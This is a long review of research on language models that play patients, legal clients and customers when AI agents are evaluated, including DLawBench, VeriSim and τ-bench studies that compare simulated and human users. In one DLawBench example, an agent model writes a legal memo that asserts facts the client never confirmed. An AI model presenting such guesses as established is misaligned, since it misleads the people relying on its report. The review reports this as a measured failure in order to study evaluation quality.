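Simulated users without a disclosure rule usually err in the opposite direction. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had two psychology experts interview simulated psychiatric patients based on 30 real case records. In one version, GPT-5.6 Terra received the raw record and an instruction to play the patient. In the other, it received a structured profile that assigned each fact one of four disclosure levels: volunteered, mentioned once the topic came up, revealed only when asked directly, or held back at first because it was sensitive. Each expert interviewed one version of every case without knowing which it was, then graded the patient with access to the source record.

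The experts flagged excessive disclosure in 11 of the 30 interviews with the plain version and in 3 of the 30 with the structured one. They also flagged artificial expression in 12 plain interviews and 2 structured ones, and their average rating for authenticity rose from 3.47 with the plain version to 4.50 out of 5 with the structured one. Oversharing is therefore common with a recent model, though not universal. The experts judged what was excessive from their own sense of how patients behave, and nobody compared the transcripts with interviews of real patients.

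The experts' first diagnosis matched the record for 24 of the plain patients and 29 of the structured ones, even though the plain patients said too much. But the structured profile also contained a life story, personality traits and some added detail about how the patient experienced the disorder. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the diagnosis shaped some of this detail, which could have given the experts clues. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of the disclosure levels.

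Other work on simulated patients points to the same weakness. Schlager and colleagues made reducing oversharing a main aim, and they report that their simulated patients overshare less than earlier ones and seem almost as realistic as human actors. *MentalHospital* (2026) found that a model with the patient's whole health record in its prompt stayed reasonably close to the facts but was not a convincing patient. Letting the model recall only selected parts of the record at each step reduced both invented facts and premature disclosure. Outside medicine, Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers were too cooperative.

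Language models playing users probably volunteer information because most of them were trained to be helpful assistants, and an assistant normally provides the relevant information in its prompt. Playing a patient who says "I've had trouble sleeping" and waits for the next question goes against that training, which would explain why builders add an instruction to hold back.

### Why an instruction to conceal can change the whole person

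An instruction to withhold facts may also change other things about the simulated user. If an actor playing the warehouse worker is told to keep quiet about the warning, the worker's age, temperament and work history stay the same. But a language model infers what she is like from the whole prompt, so a new instruction can also change how it portrays her.

Gui and Toubia (2025) showed in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that changing one detail in a prompt can change what a simulated person assumes about the rest of the situation. They asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a shopper looking at one of 40 grocery products and varied only the price, from zero to twice the normal level. When they asked the simulated shopper what the product had cost last time, the answer rose with the current price, although a past price can't depend on today's. The assumed price of a competing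 product and the number of days until the product expired rose as well.

The simulated demand was also wrong. Gui and Toubia asked about 1,000 people, recruited to represent the US population, whether they would buy the same products, and the share willing to buy fell as the price rose. Among simulated shoppers, the share first rose and then fell, even after the researchers left out the price of zero. An experiment on price needs everything else to stay the same, but in everyday data a high price often goes with good quality or an expensive shop, and a model trained on such data learns that association.

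Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, extend the argument to conversations with agents. Write $L$ for the traits stated in the prompt, $x$ for a possible full description of the person, including unstated traits, and $A$ for the condition under test. The average result $Y$ that a simulation produces is then, written as a sum,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A, L] = \sum_x \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A, x, L]\; P(x \mid A, L).$$

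The first factor is how a person of type $x$ responds under condition $A$. The second is how often the model plays that type of person. In a randomised trial with real people, the second factor is $P(x \mid L)$, because random assignment can't change who people were beforehand. In a simulation, it can depend on $A$. If it does, a comparison between two conditions mixes a real effect with a change of population.

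A concealment instruction provides a worked example, with invented figures. Let $A$ be the instruction to hide the warning, and let $Y$ be the share of *harmless* facts that the client reveals, such as her years of service. Suppose the model can play her as talkative or guarded. A talkative client reveals 90% of the harmless facts and a guarded one 50%, with or without the instruction. If the model plays her as guarded in 20% of conversations without the instruction, the average is

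$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 82\%.$$

Now suppose that the instruction to hide the warning makes the model play her as guarded in 70% of conversations. The average becomes

$$0.3 \times 90\% + 0.7 \times 50\% = 62\%.$$

The agent loses 20 points of coverage on facts that the instruction never mentioned. Real clients with something to hide may be more guarded in general, so this effect could be realistic. But it would be a mistake to compare the two conditions and attribute the whole drop to the agent's failure to uncover the warning.

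The agent can cause the same kind of shift. Lin and colleagues imagine two health-coaching agents that each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. One agent discusses exercise in technical terms, and the model simulating the man begins to play a serious athlete. The other agent uses general language, and the model plays a less active man. If the less active man reports greater satisfaction, his agent may be better, or he may be easier to please. A legal benchmark has the same problem if a lawyer agent's formal manner makes the model play a more cautious client.

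Lin and colleagues also looked for such shifts by asking simulated users about traits that no conversation should alter, and found them in several major model families. Stating more traits in the prompt reduced the shifts when the traits were relevant to the experiment. Less relevant traits helped only sometimes, and sometimes made the shifts worse. Gui and Toubia point to another drawback of adding details. When the prompt mentions a competing product's price, the simulated shopper focuses on it more than real shoppers would. They prefer to tell the model how the experiment varies the price, which improved the results with every model they tried. Neither paper measures the effect of telling a simulated client to conceal something, so how much that instruction changes the client in other ways remains an open question.

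### Exaggerated instructions

Models can also exaggerate a trait they are told to show. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied the instructions about mood and manner in many τ-bench tasks. When told it was "extremely distraught", Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." Such instructions increased the average length of GPT-5-mini's messages from 514 to 1,218 characters and made frustrated wording about eight times as common, but they hardly changed GPT-4o's tone. Models may interpret "guarded" or "reluctant" just as differently, with one hesitating slightly and another refusing to talk.

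Zhu and colleagues then removed the instructions about manner and kept the task details. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, average success on the retail tasks rose from 61.4% to 68.4%, and it rose with each of the six models that played the customer. Average success on the airline tasks barely changed. They conclude that the instructions made the retail tasks artificially hard. But exaggerated emotion can't be the whole explanation, because the largest gain, almost 17 points, came when the customer was played by GPT-4o, whose tone had changed least.

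Instructions about style can also change what the simulated customer discloses. In one airline task, the customer wanted to cancel two reservations without affecting the other passengers. Zhu and colleagues told the model to keep that content but write like a real, terse chatbot user. The simulated customer asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four. The effect can also be useful, as when a terse style made Claude 3 Sonnet hold back information that the task required it to withhold but that it tended to volunteer.

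Their remedy is to take the style from real people. They drew up profiles of 7,275 chatbot users, each a list of short commands with examples from the person's own messages. The examples show the model how far to take each habit, because commands alone can lead to caricature. A judge model then compared simulated conversations with 600 real ones. One criterion was how users ask questions and share information, for instance all at once or in scattered pieces. Simulated users with a profile matched the real ones on this criterion in 36% of conversations, up from 7.7% without one. But the criterion covers only how people spread out what they say, and a transcript can't show what they chose to leave out.

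## How do scores change when a simulated client becomes less forthcoming?

Most benchmarks give a simulated user one manner per case, so readers can't tell from the scores how much an agent's result depends on that manner. In DLawBench, the legal test built from court opinions, however, each agent interviews the client in every case four times. The client has the same facts each time but a different attitude to the lawyer.

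### One case, four clients

The benchmark covers 264 Chinese and 197 US cases. In about two thirds of its 5,532 pairs of client beliefs and court findings, the court rejected or corrected the client's version. The simulated client is told to believe its own version, so even a client who hides nothing can mislead the agent. The annotators had to tie each mistaken belief to dates, documents, payments or other facts that the client could mention, so that a careful lawyer could discover the mistake.

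Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays all the clients, with instructions to share a fact only when the lawyer raises the topic, to keep replies to two or three short sentences, and to admit when it doesn't know something. Only the descriptions of the client's attitude and way of speaking change across the four interviews.

| Style | Attitude to the lawyer | Way of speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Has basic trust in the lawyer and provides whatever the case needs | Clear and organised, like a work briefing |
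| Dependent | Is anxious and lost in legal matters; answers questions but won't lead the conversation | Hesitant, with tangents and requests for the lawyer's opinion |
| Withdrawn | Doubts that the lawyer is on the client's side; dodges direct or sensitive questions or claims not to remember | Short, flat answers with few details |
| Adversarial | Wants to win and resents being questioned | Blunt, interrupts and insists on a point of view |

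The agent sees the jurisdiction and a neutral opening statement, but not the case facts or a label for the client's style. The panel has three judge models but excludes any judge from the same company as the agent.

The score for gathering information, called elicitation, is the average of two shares:

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{facts covered}}{\text{all facts}} + \frac{\text{expected questions asked}}{\text{all expected questions}}\right).$$

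The score for legal reasoning, called resolution, also averages two shares. The first is the share of facts that the memo reports in line with the court's findings, and the second is the share of legal points on the annotators' list that it addresses. A third score, fidelity, is the share of the memo's factual claims that are supported by the conversation or the case materials.

Legal experts checked 422 of the panel's decisions about questions and legal points, and the panel agreed with the experts' majority on 95.5% of them. The judging therefore seems sound enough to take the differences between clients seriously.

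### Which clients lower the scores

GPT-5.5, the best of the 26 models compared, rarely made unsupported claims, scoring about 0.93 out of 1 for fidelity. But it often failed to ask what a lawyer should ask or to correct the client's misunderstandings, scoring 0.707 for elicitation and 0.562 for resolution.

Dependent and Withdrawn clients lowered scores the most, for both information gathering and legal reasoning. Scores with Adversarial clients were much closer to those with Cooperative clients. This is plausible because an angry client who complains about the other side may still mention a date or document that the agent can ask about, while a Withdrawn client gives the agent much less to follow up on.

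The drop with Dependent clients is more surprising, because they are prompted to answer whatever the lawyer asks. It may be partly because a tangent takes up much of a reply limited to three sentences. DLawBench also reports that agents tend to follow a dependent client's preferred theory and look for legal support for it instead of testing it.

In one example, the client is an accountant who claimed a larger bonus, arguing that the employer should have paid it at the rate for a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6 interviewed the Dependent version of this client. It covered 95% of the facts and asked 75% of the expected questions, for an elicitation score of 0.85. It made no unsupported claims, so its fidelity score was perfect. Its resolution score was only 0.05. In its memo, the model treated the dispute as one about unpaid wages without first establishing whether any contract or policy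 entitled the client to the bonus. A single interview can't show that the client's dependence caused this mistake, since the model might have made it with the Cooperative client too.

Overall, models do worse with the clients who most need guidance, which the builders call a paradox. Any lawyer would also find it harder to write a good memo after interviewing an evasive client. We would need to know how much an experienced lawyer's score drops with the same simulated clients to show that the models have a special weakness.

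Unless less forthcoming clients lower every agent's score equally, the agents' ranking depends on the mix of clients. DLawBench gives each client style equal weight because every agent meets every client. This is a design choice and doesn't reflect how often lawyers meet each kind of client. In an invented example, agent A scores 60 with Cooperative clients and 40 with Withdrawn ones, while agent B scores 52 and 46. With equal numbers of each, A leads by 50 to 49. If four out of five clients are Withdrawn, B leads by about 47 to 44.

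DLawBench's rankings differ between its Chinese and US cases. The same four models lead on both, but Kimi-K2.6 is fifth for resolution on the Chinese cases and twelfth on the US ones, while Grok 4.1 Fast moves from twenty-first to eleventh. An overall ranking can therefore mislead a developer whose mix of clients differs from the benchmark's.

### What a Withdrawn client leaves out

One of the Chinese cases concerns a factory worker, Huang, who was injured on 17 July 2009. On 3 August the employer applied to have the injury officially recognized as work-related. The next day, as Huang left hospital, Huang and the employer signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan. With earlier payments, Huang received just under 7,000 yuan. An assessment the following February found a grade-ten disability, which would have entitled Huang to far more.

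Huang believes that the agreement is invalid because the factory applied pressure. The appeal court disagreed about the legal grounds but revoked the agreement as grossly unfair. Huang had signed it before the disability assessment, without knowing about the employer's application, and for much less than the law provides. The order of events in early August is therefore central to the case.

When the agent asks targeted questions, the Cooperative client supplies the dates, the amounts and a list of available records. The Withdrawn client offers fragments: the accident happened at the factory, the boss paid some of the medical bills, and Huang signed on the day of leaving hospital and later heard something about grade ten. Unless the agent asks about specific documents, this client may not mention the employer's application the day before the signing, the date of the assessment, the clause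 in which Huang gave up further claims, the earlier payments or an attempt at arbitration.

Several of these omissions hurt Huang's case. The employer's application is among the facts that best support revoking the agreement, and a client who hid only unfavourable facts, as in IELegal, would have disclosed it to any lawyer who asked. DLawBench's Withdrawn client holds back because it distrusts the lawyer, whether or not a fact helps the case. This is closer to why some real clients stay silent, but it makes the score harder to interpret. A low score could mean that the agent has trouble with sensitive topics in particular, or only that it needs more detail than this client will give.

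The ten-turn limit can also lower the score when a client reveals less per reply. An average case has twelve facts, so a client who gives two per reply can reveal them all in six turns. A client who gives one per reply can reveal at most ten before the limit, which caps coverage at 83% even with perfect questions. The rates of one and two facts per reply are invented for illustration.

### Certainty without evidence

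In another Chinese case, the agent had turns left but still wrote as if it had the client's answers. The client complained that an online post alleging abuse of a child had violated the child's privacy, reputation and right to control the use of their image. Kimi-K2.6 interviewed the Withdrawn version of the client, whose replies averaged about 67 characters. The client evaded questions about whether the photo hid the child's face, whether the post gave identifying details and where the allegation came from.

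These points could decide the case, because a post that hides the child's identity and reports a genuine suspicion of abuse may be lawful. Kimi-K2.6 asked useful questions about screenshots, links and the account behind the post, but it didn't press the client on these points and stopped after eight of the ten turns. Its memo then stated that the post showed the child's face and real name and that the abuse allegation was fabricated, and it recommended seeking deletion, an apology and damages.

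The memo scored zero for resolution, so the benchmark did detect the failure. But coverage was 82%, even though the agent had asked only 29% of the expected questions. DLawBench counts a fact as covered if the memo discusses the topic, even inaccurately, so an agent can keep its coverage high by guessing about whatever the client wouldn't discuss. Coverage alone may therefore understate the effect of a Withdrawn client.

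The fidelity score is supposed to catch such guesses, and here it fell to 0.78. But the judge models accept a claim if it is supported by either the conversation or the case facts, which the agent never saw. A correct guess that the photo showed the child's face can therefore pass even though the client never said so. Only wrong guesses are certain to lower the score. A stricter check would compare the memo with the conversation alone and give credit for stating clearly what remains unknown.

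### What holding the case fixed can prove

DLawBench gives good evidence that the client's manner affects the score, because its four clients share the same facts, model and basic rules. Comparing different cases couldn't show this, since the cases with quiet clients might be harder. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary when the same interview is repeated, but chance is unlikely to explain a consistent difference across hundreds of cases.

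It is less clear which part of the client's manner lowers the score. The Withdrawn prompt combines distrust, short answers and false claims of forgetting, and the builders treat the two prompt passages as a single change, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A client who distrusts the lawyer but speaks at length might lower the score less, or a trusting client who says little might lower it just as much.

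The prompt also conflicts with IELegal on what counts as good questioning. In IELegal, the client must answer honestly when asked directly about an unfavourable fact. DLawBench's Withdrawn client dodges questions that are too direct or sensitive and opens up only when the lawyer makes it feel safe. An agent trained to ask "Did you hit him?" might do well on IELegal and badly on DLawBench. Both kinds of client probably exist, but neither benchmark has evidence of how common they are.

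DLawBench based the styles on the interpersonal circumplex, a psychological model that arranges ways of dealing with other people around a circle, and refined them with lawyers' experience of consultations. To test whether people could recognise the styles, it had annotators with legal backgrounds match four anonymous excerpts from the same case, one in each style, to the four labels. The annotators labelled 96.9% of the excerpts correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

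This confirms that the client model follows its style instructions and that the four clients behave differently. But annotators could match four caricatures just as easily. The prompts supply typical phrases, such as "Listen to me" for the Adversarial client and "What do you think?" for the Dependent one, which an annotator could use to tell them apart. Matching is also easier than judging each excerpt separately, because anyone who recognises three styles can identify the fourth by elimination. The annotators did not have to judge whether a real client would talk like this. The builders note that real clients may mix styles or change during a conversation, for instance by cooperating on the facts but withdrawing when a subject becomes sensitive.

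The distinction matters for claims about access to justice. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that most legal benchmarks measure an upper bound on performance, because legal experts have already prepared the facts the model receives. People who represent themselves bury important facts or leave them out, so how much a model helps them depends on how well it handles poor input. Testing agents with Withdrawn and Dependent clients begins to measure this, but it doesn't establish a lower bound, because real people could be harder or easier to interview than these clients.

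### Patients who forget, exaggerate or hold back

Medical agents also do worse when the simulated patient becomes harder to understand. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) separates six barriers to communication: poor memory, limited health literacy, strong emotion, a rambling style, reluctance to discuss stigmatised subjects, and fixed ideas about the diagnosis. Each has five levels, from 0 for an ideal patient to 4 for an extreme one. In the main experiment, every "noisy" patient had two barriers at levels between 1 and 3.

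The 300 cases came from a synthetic set of diagnoses and from real emergency department records. Llama-3.1-70B played the patient without seeing the diagnosis. In a separate role, the same model split each reply into individual medical claims and checked them against the patient's record, using a large medical vocabulary, before the reply reached the agent. It accepted "my blood pressure pill" for a patient who takes metoprolol but rejected "my diabetes pill" for one without diabetes. After a rejection, the patient had two chances to correct the reply before the system replaced it with "I'm not sure". The check also required omissions to fit the patient's assigned barriers.

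| Agent | Correct diagnoses, ideal patient | Correct diagnoses, noisy patient | Drop in percentage points | Increase in conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 | 35.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.2% | 63.1% | 16.1 | 36.0% |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 | 35.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2% | 41.8% | 22.4 | 50.0% |
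| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 | 55.1% |

The seven agents rank in the same order with both kinds of patient, but the gap between the best and the worst grows from 26.5 to 35.7 percentage points. A developer could use either patient to pick the best of these models, but would reach very different conclusions with each about whether a small model is good enough. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how far current models' scores would fall.

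The limit of 40 turns left plenty of room for more questions, unlike DLawBench's limit of ten. The agents continued for longer but still made more wrong diagnoses, so a shortage of turns is unlikely to be the main cause. Invented symptoms can't explain the whole drop either. Human reviewers found departures from the record in 6.7% of conversations, and even if all of these had led to wrong diagnoses, they would account for less than half of the smallest drop.

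Mansouri and colleagues also varied the number of barriers with Qwen-2.5-72B as the agent. Adding barriers made the test harder but also made the simulated patient less believable. One barrier lowered the score by 9.7 points, two by 15.3 and three by 18. The patient's realism rating fell from 4.18 to 4.05 and then to 3.71 out of 5, because several problems in one short reply began to sound unnatural.

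Only reluctance involves deliberate concealment, so withholding alone doesn't explain the drop of 15 to 25 points. Mansouri and colleagues attributed 43.6% of the diagnostic failures to irrelevant or emotional replies that misdirected the agent, and 38.2% to everyday expressions that the agent failed to clarify. In the remaining 18.2%, the agent settled on a diagnosis too early, particularly when a patient had withheld an important symptom.

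One printed conversation, which uses a more extreme level of emotion than the main experiment, shows how concealment can contribute to a wrong diagnosis. A 21-year-old man with an early HIV infection describes fever, night sweats, weight loss and swollen glands. Asked about sores, he mentions those in his mouth and starts to say that he may have others, then says the subject is embarrassing and asks to move on. His instructions allow him to admit such things after sympathetic questioning, but the agent asks nothing more and suggests infectious mononucleosis. Mansouri and colleagues attribute the error to the hidden genital sores. However, the patient had signalled that he was leaving something out, and the symptoms he described were already reason to consider an HIV test.

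The evidence that the patients are realistic is stronger than DLawBench's but still limited. A physician and a nurse rated 300 conversations on questions such as whether the replies sounded natural and humanlike, and gave an average of 4.05 out of 5. They knew which barriers each patient was supposed to show and had no real consultations to compare the conversations with.

The drop in scores may also be exaggerated because both experiments start with someone unusually easy to interview. At level 0, the ideal patient says "epigastric pain" instead of "stomach ache", remembers exact dates and times, and talks about alcohol, drugs and sexual history without hesitation. Few people describe an illness that way. DLawBench's Cooperative client similarly speaks as if giving a work briefing. If ordinary patients and clients fall somewhere between these cooperative users and the reluctant ones, the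 drop from an ordinary person to a reluctant one is smaller than either experiment suggests. Finding out where ordinary people fall requires having them take the simulated user's place.

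## How do scores change when people take the simulated user's place?

In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, a person can easily take the simulated customer's place by reading the same instruction and chatting with the same agent. The same program grades the result. Zhou and colleagues did this for all 165 tasks with 451 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They collected three conversations per task, each from a different batch of people. They also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

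The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. A developer who tested only with one of those models would overstate the agent's success with these participants by about 14 percentage points.

The opposite happened with four models trained specifically to talk like users, or like people in general. The agent did worse with each of them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following a complicated instruction. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that a simulated user is realistic.

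The agent's score with human users may be somewhat high. GPT-5 graded each participant's role-play and survey answers, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that passed. This filter removed people who ignored part of the instruction or made up a user ID. Some of them were probably careless workers, but real customers also misread and misremember things, so the agent might do a little worse with an unfiltered group.

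Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passed. Neither success rate therefore measures the share of customers who were satisfied.

### What people tell the agent, and when

Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers put more specific information in their messages than people do and give more of it at the start. On a subset of 50 tasks, customers simulated by GPT-5-mini wrote 43% of their words in their first two messages, compared with 32% for people. UserLM-8B gave 4.8 identifiers (names of orders, e-mail addresses and the like) per message, compared with 2.6 for people. Of the messages people wrote, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

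In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and the order number, the human participant typed only the name and ZIP code. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave those two facts in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The simulated customer finished in three turns and the person in eight. What they told the agent explains only part of that difference, because the agent failed on its first attempt to look up the person's account and had to ask again.

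These measures don't capture what a customer holds back. Someone who volunteered every fact in eight short messages would look human on most of them. The tasks also give customers little reason to hide anything. The study is good evidence that simulated customers make an agent's job easier by being orderly and complete, but it can't show whether a simulated client hides a written warning from their lawyer as a real client would.

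We also don't know how much of the agent's extra success comes from early disclosure, because simulated customers differed from people in other ways that could help the agent. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and was more than twice as likely as people to suggest another way forward. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. The share of its words that came in the first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, closer to the human figure. But the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the agent's success rates moved further from its rates with people. Because the prompt changed several habits at once, this experiment can't isolate the effect of disclosure either.

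### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the plain average of six parts, four of which concern behaviour. For each behavioural measure, such as the share of polite messages, they compare the model's value $M$ with the human value $H$:

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

Equal values give a score of 100. For politeness, GPT-4o's value was 49% and people's was 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48. The fifth part compares the model's ratings of the agent with people's ratings in a survey. The sixth is 100 minus the calibration error, which is the average gap in success rates, in percentage points, across levels of task difficulty.

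The table lists DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model on the index, beside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The column for people shows how closely separate batches of participants matched one another.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
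| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **60.3** |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest scores on the index, yet its task outcomes match people's as closely as two batches of people matched each other. A simulated user can apparently talk quite unlike a customer and still produce about the right success rates. Conversely, GPT-5.1 reacts to errors more like a person than any other model in the study, but its calibration error is 17 points, about twice the error between batches of people.

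The index is therefore a poor guide to how far an agent's score is off. Task outcomes make up only a sixth of it, so an extra calibration error of 12 points lowers the index by just two. It may also miss the disclosure fault itself. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), made simulated users for coding and design work state requirements at the outset that would otherwise have emerged later. The behavioural part of the index did not fall reliably. It also missed the other nine faults the team introduced, including a changed goal and a user who approves broken work. The team tested long sessions that produce software and documents, so the index may do better on the customer-service tasks it was designed for.

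### Eighteen shopping tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues used fewer tasks and a more varied group of people. They ran each τ-bench retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each tried four of these 18 tasks with the same agent. The team removed names and personality notes from the instructions so that participants would write in their own way.

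Because of how they chose the tasks, the success rate with the simulated customer is exactly 50%. With US participants it was 45.2%. The overall difference is less than five points, but errors in opposite directions bring the calibration error to 15.1. Each level has about a sixth of the conversations, so the error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{6}\Bigl(|30.8-0| + |39.0-60| + \text{the gaps at the other four levels}\Bigr) \approx 15.1.$$

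The first term comes from the hardest tasks, on which the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. The second comes from tasks on which it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer and 39% of the time with people. These two groups of tasks account for more than half of the error.

The averages also hide large differences between groups of US participants.

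| Group | Success, Standard American English | Success, African American Vernacular English | Calibration error, Standard | Calibration error, African American Vernacular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| Aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| Aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The gap between dialects remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. All the speakers of Standard American English were White and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, while most groups had about 40. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and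 Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries could easily be due to chance.

A single simulated customer gives one success rate for everybody. A developer who looked only at the 50% figure would not see that the agent's success rate was 11 points lower for one group of customers than for another. Using a different model to simulate the customer changes the overall rate but still doesn't show differences between groups. On the full set of retail tasks, the rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

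### Do simulated users understate success on the hardest tasks?

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that scores do change, since people succeeded on almost a third of attempts at tasks where the simulated customer never did. But they used the same five simulated runs of each task to pick the hardest group and to calculate that group's simulated success rate. An agent that would solve a task 20% of the time in the long run has a $0.8^5$, or 33%, chance of failing all five. Some tasks probably landed in the hardest group through bad luck, so new runs with the same simulated customer would produce some successes. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme when measured again.

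The size of the effect depends on how the tasks' long-run success rates are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, then a task with $k$ successes in five runs has an expected success rate of

$$\frac{k+1}{7}$$

in later runs. That is 14% for the hardest group and 86% for the easiest. Under this assumption, people who behaved exactly like the simulated customer would still produce a calibration error of about 8.6 points.

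A later experiment by Seshadri and colleagues fits this explanation. When they told the simulated customer to use fewer polite phrases and reran the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different difficulty level. They took this as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt, but if success rates were evenly spread, about 11 tasks would be expected to move even with the same prompt.

Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the whole gap on the hardest tasks, because 30.8% is more than twice 14%. But that group contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the remainder. The simulation may well have understated success on these tasks, though probably by less than 31 points. New simulated runs on the chosen tasks, used only for the comparison, would give a fairer estimate.

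The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks is harder to explain away, because the formula gives 57% for tasks with three successes in five runs, still far above the 39% with people. The differences between dialect groups don't depend on the difficulty labels either, since all groups worked on the same tasks.

Zhou and colleagues' larger study is less exposed to this problem. They based each task's difficulty on the agent's average success across all the simulated customers, so a few lucky or unlucky runs with one model have little effect. They also compared batches of people with one another and found a calibration error of 8.1 points. Most of the models had errors between 8 and 15 points, so part of each error would probably appear even if a second group of people replaced the simulation.

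### Asking a chatbot for medical advice

Outside customer service, the largest comparison is an Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of which was titled *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a patient in everyday life, such as someone with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose the care the patient needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website.

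When the researchers gave the full description directly to the three models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in under 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing care and worse at naming conditions.

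Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment in 300 conversations with GPT-4o playing the participant. The simulated participants chose the right care 57.3% of the time. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which overstated human participants' success by more than 26 percentage points.

The transcripts suggest that one cause is that people gave the model incomplete information. In a random sample of 30 human conversations, 16 began with a message that left out information needed for the diagnosis, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant seems to have withheld details on purpose to test the model's suggestions against them.

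Disclosure can't explain the whole gap, however. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the human conversations, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often. The simulated participant had an advantage in choosing an answer, because GPT-4o kept its medical knowledge even though it was told it had none. The 26-point gap therefore reflects both what users disclosed and how they used the advice. In a legal interview that ends with the agent's own memo, only disclosure would affect the score.

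The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues plotted people's success in each scenario against the simulated participants' success. If the two had matched, the slope would have been 1. For choosing the level of care, it was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the chatbot, and for naming conditions it was about zero or slightly negative. The slopes for care may make the simulation look worse than it is. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the simulated participants chose the right level of care either every time or never. When simulated results jump between 0 and 100% while human results vary less, the slope is shallow even if the simulation ranks the scenarios correctly. This doesn't explain the results for naming conditions, which showed no relationship between human and simulated success.

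Bean and colleagues collected the human data in autumn 2024, so the success rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. The finding about simulation will probably hold for longer, because it depends on how people choose what to say and what to believe. Using a more capable model in the participant's role could widen the gap between simulated and human results.

### When simulated and human rankings agree

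Both τ-bench studies tested only one agent with people, so they can show that a success rate is too high or too low, but not whether testing with simulated users would give the wrong agent the highest score out of several.

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine language models and rate each model from 1 to 10. People either worked on a maths problem with the model as tutor or wrote a document with its help. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations, which a judge model rated. In the basic version, the simulated maths student wrote about 90 words per message, while people wrote 16. Giving GPT-4o a profile of the real user, with details such as message length, how often the person asked for clarification and how they reacted to suggestions, reduced the average in maths to about 24 words.

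Agreement here is measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With profiles, the correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. These results are the best evidence that a carefully described simulated user can stand in for people. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, and one with a person cost more than five dollars.

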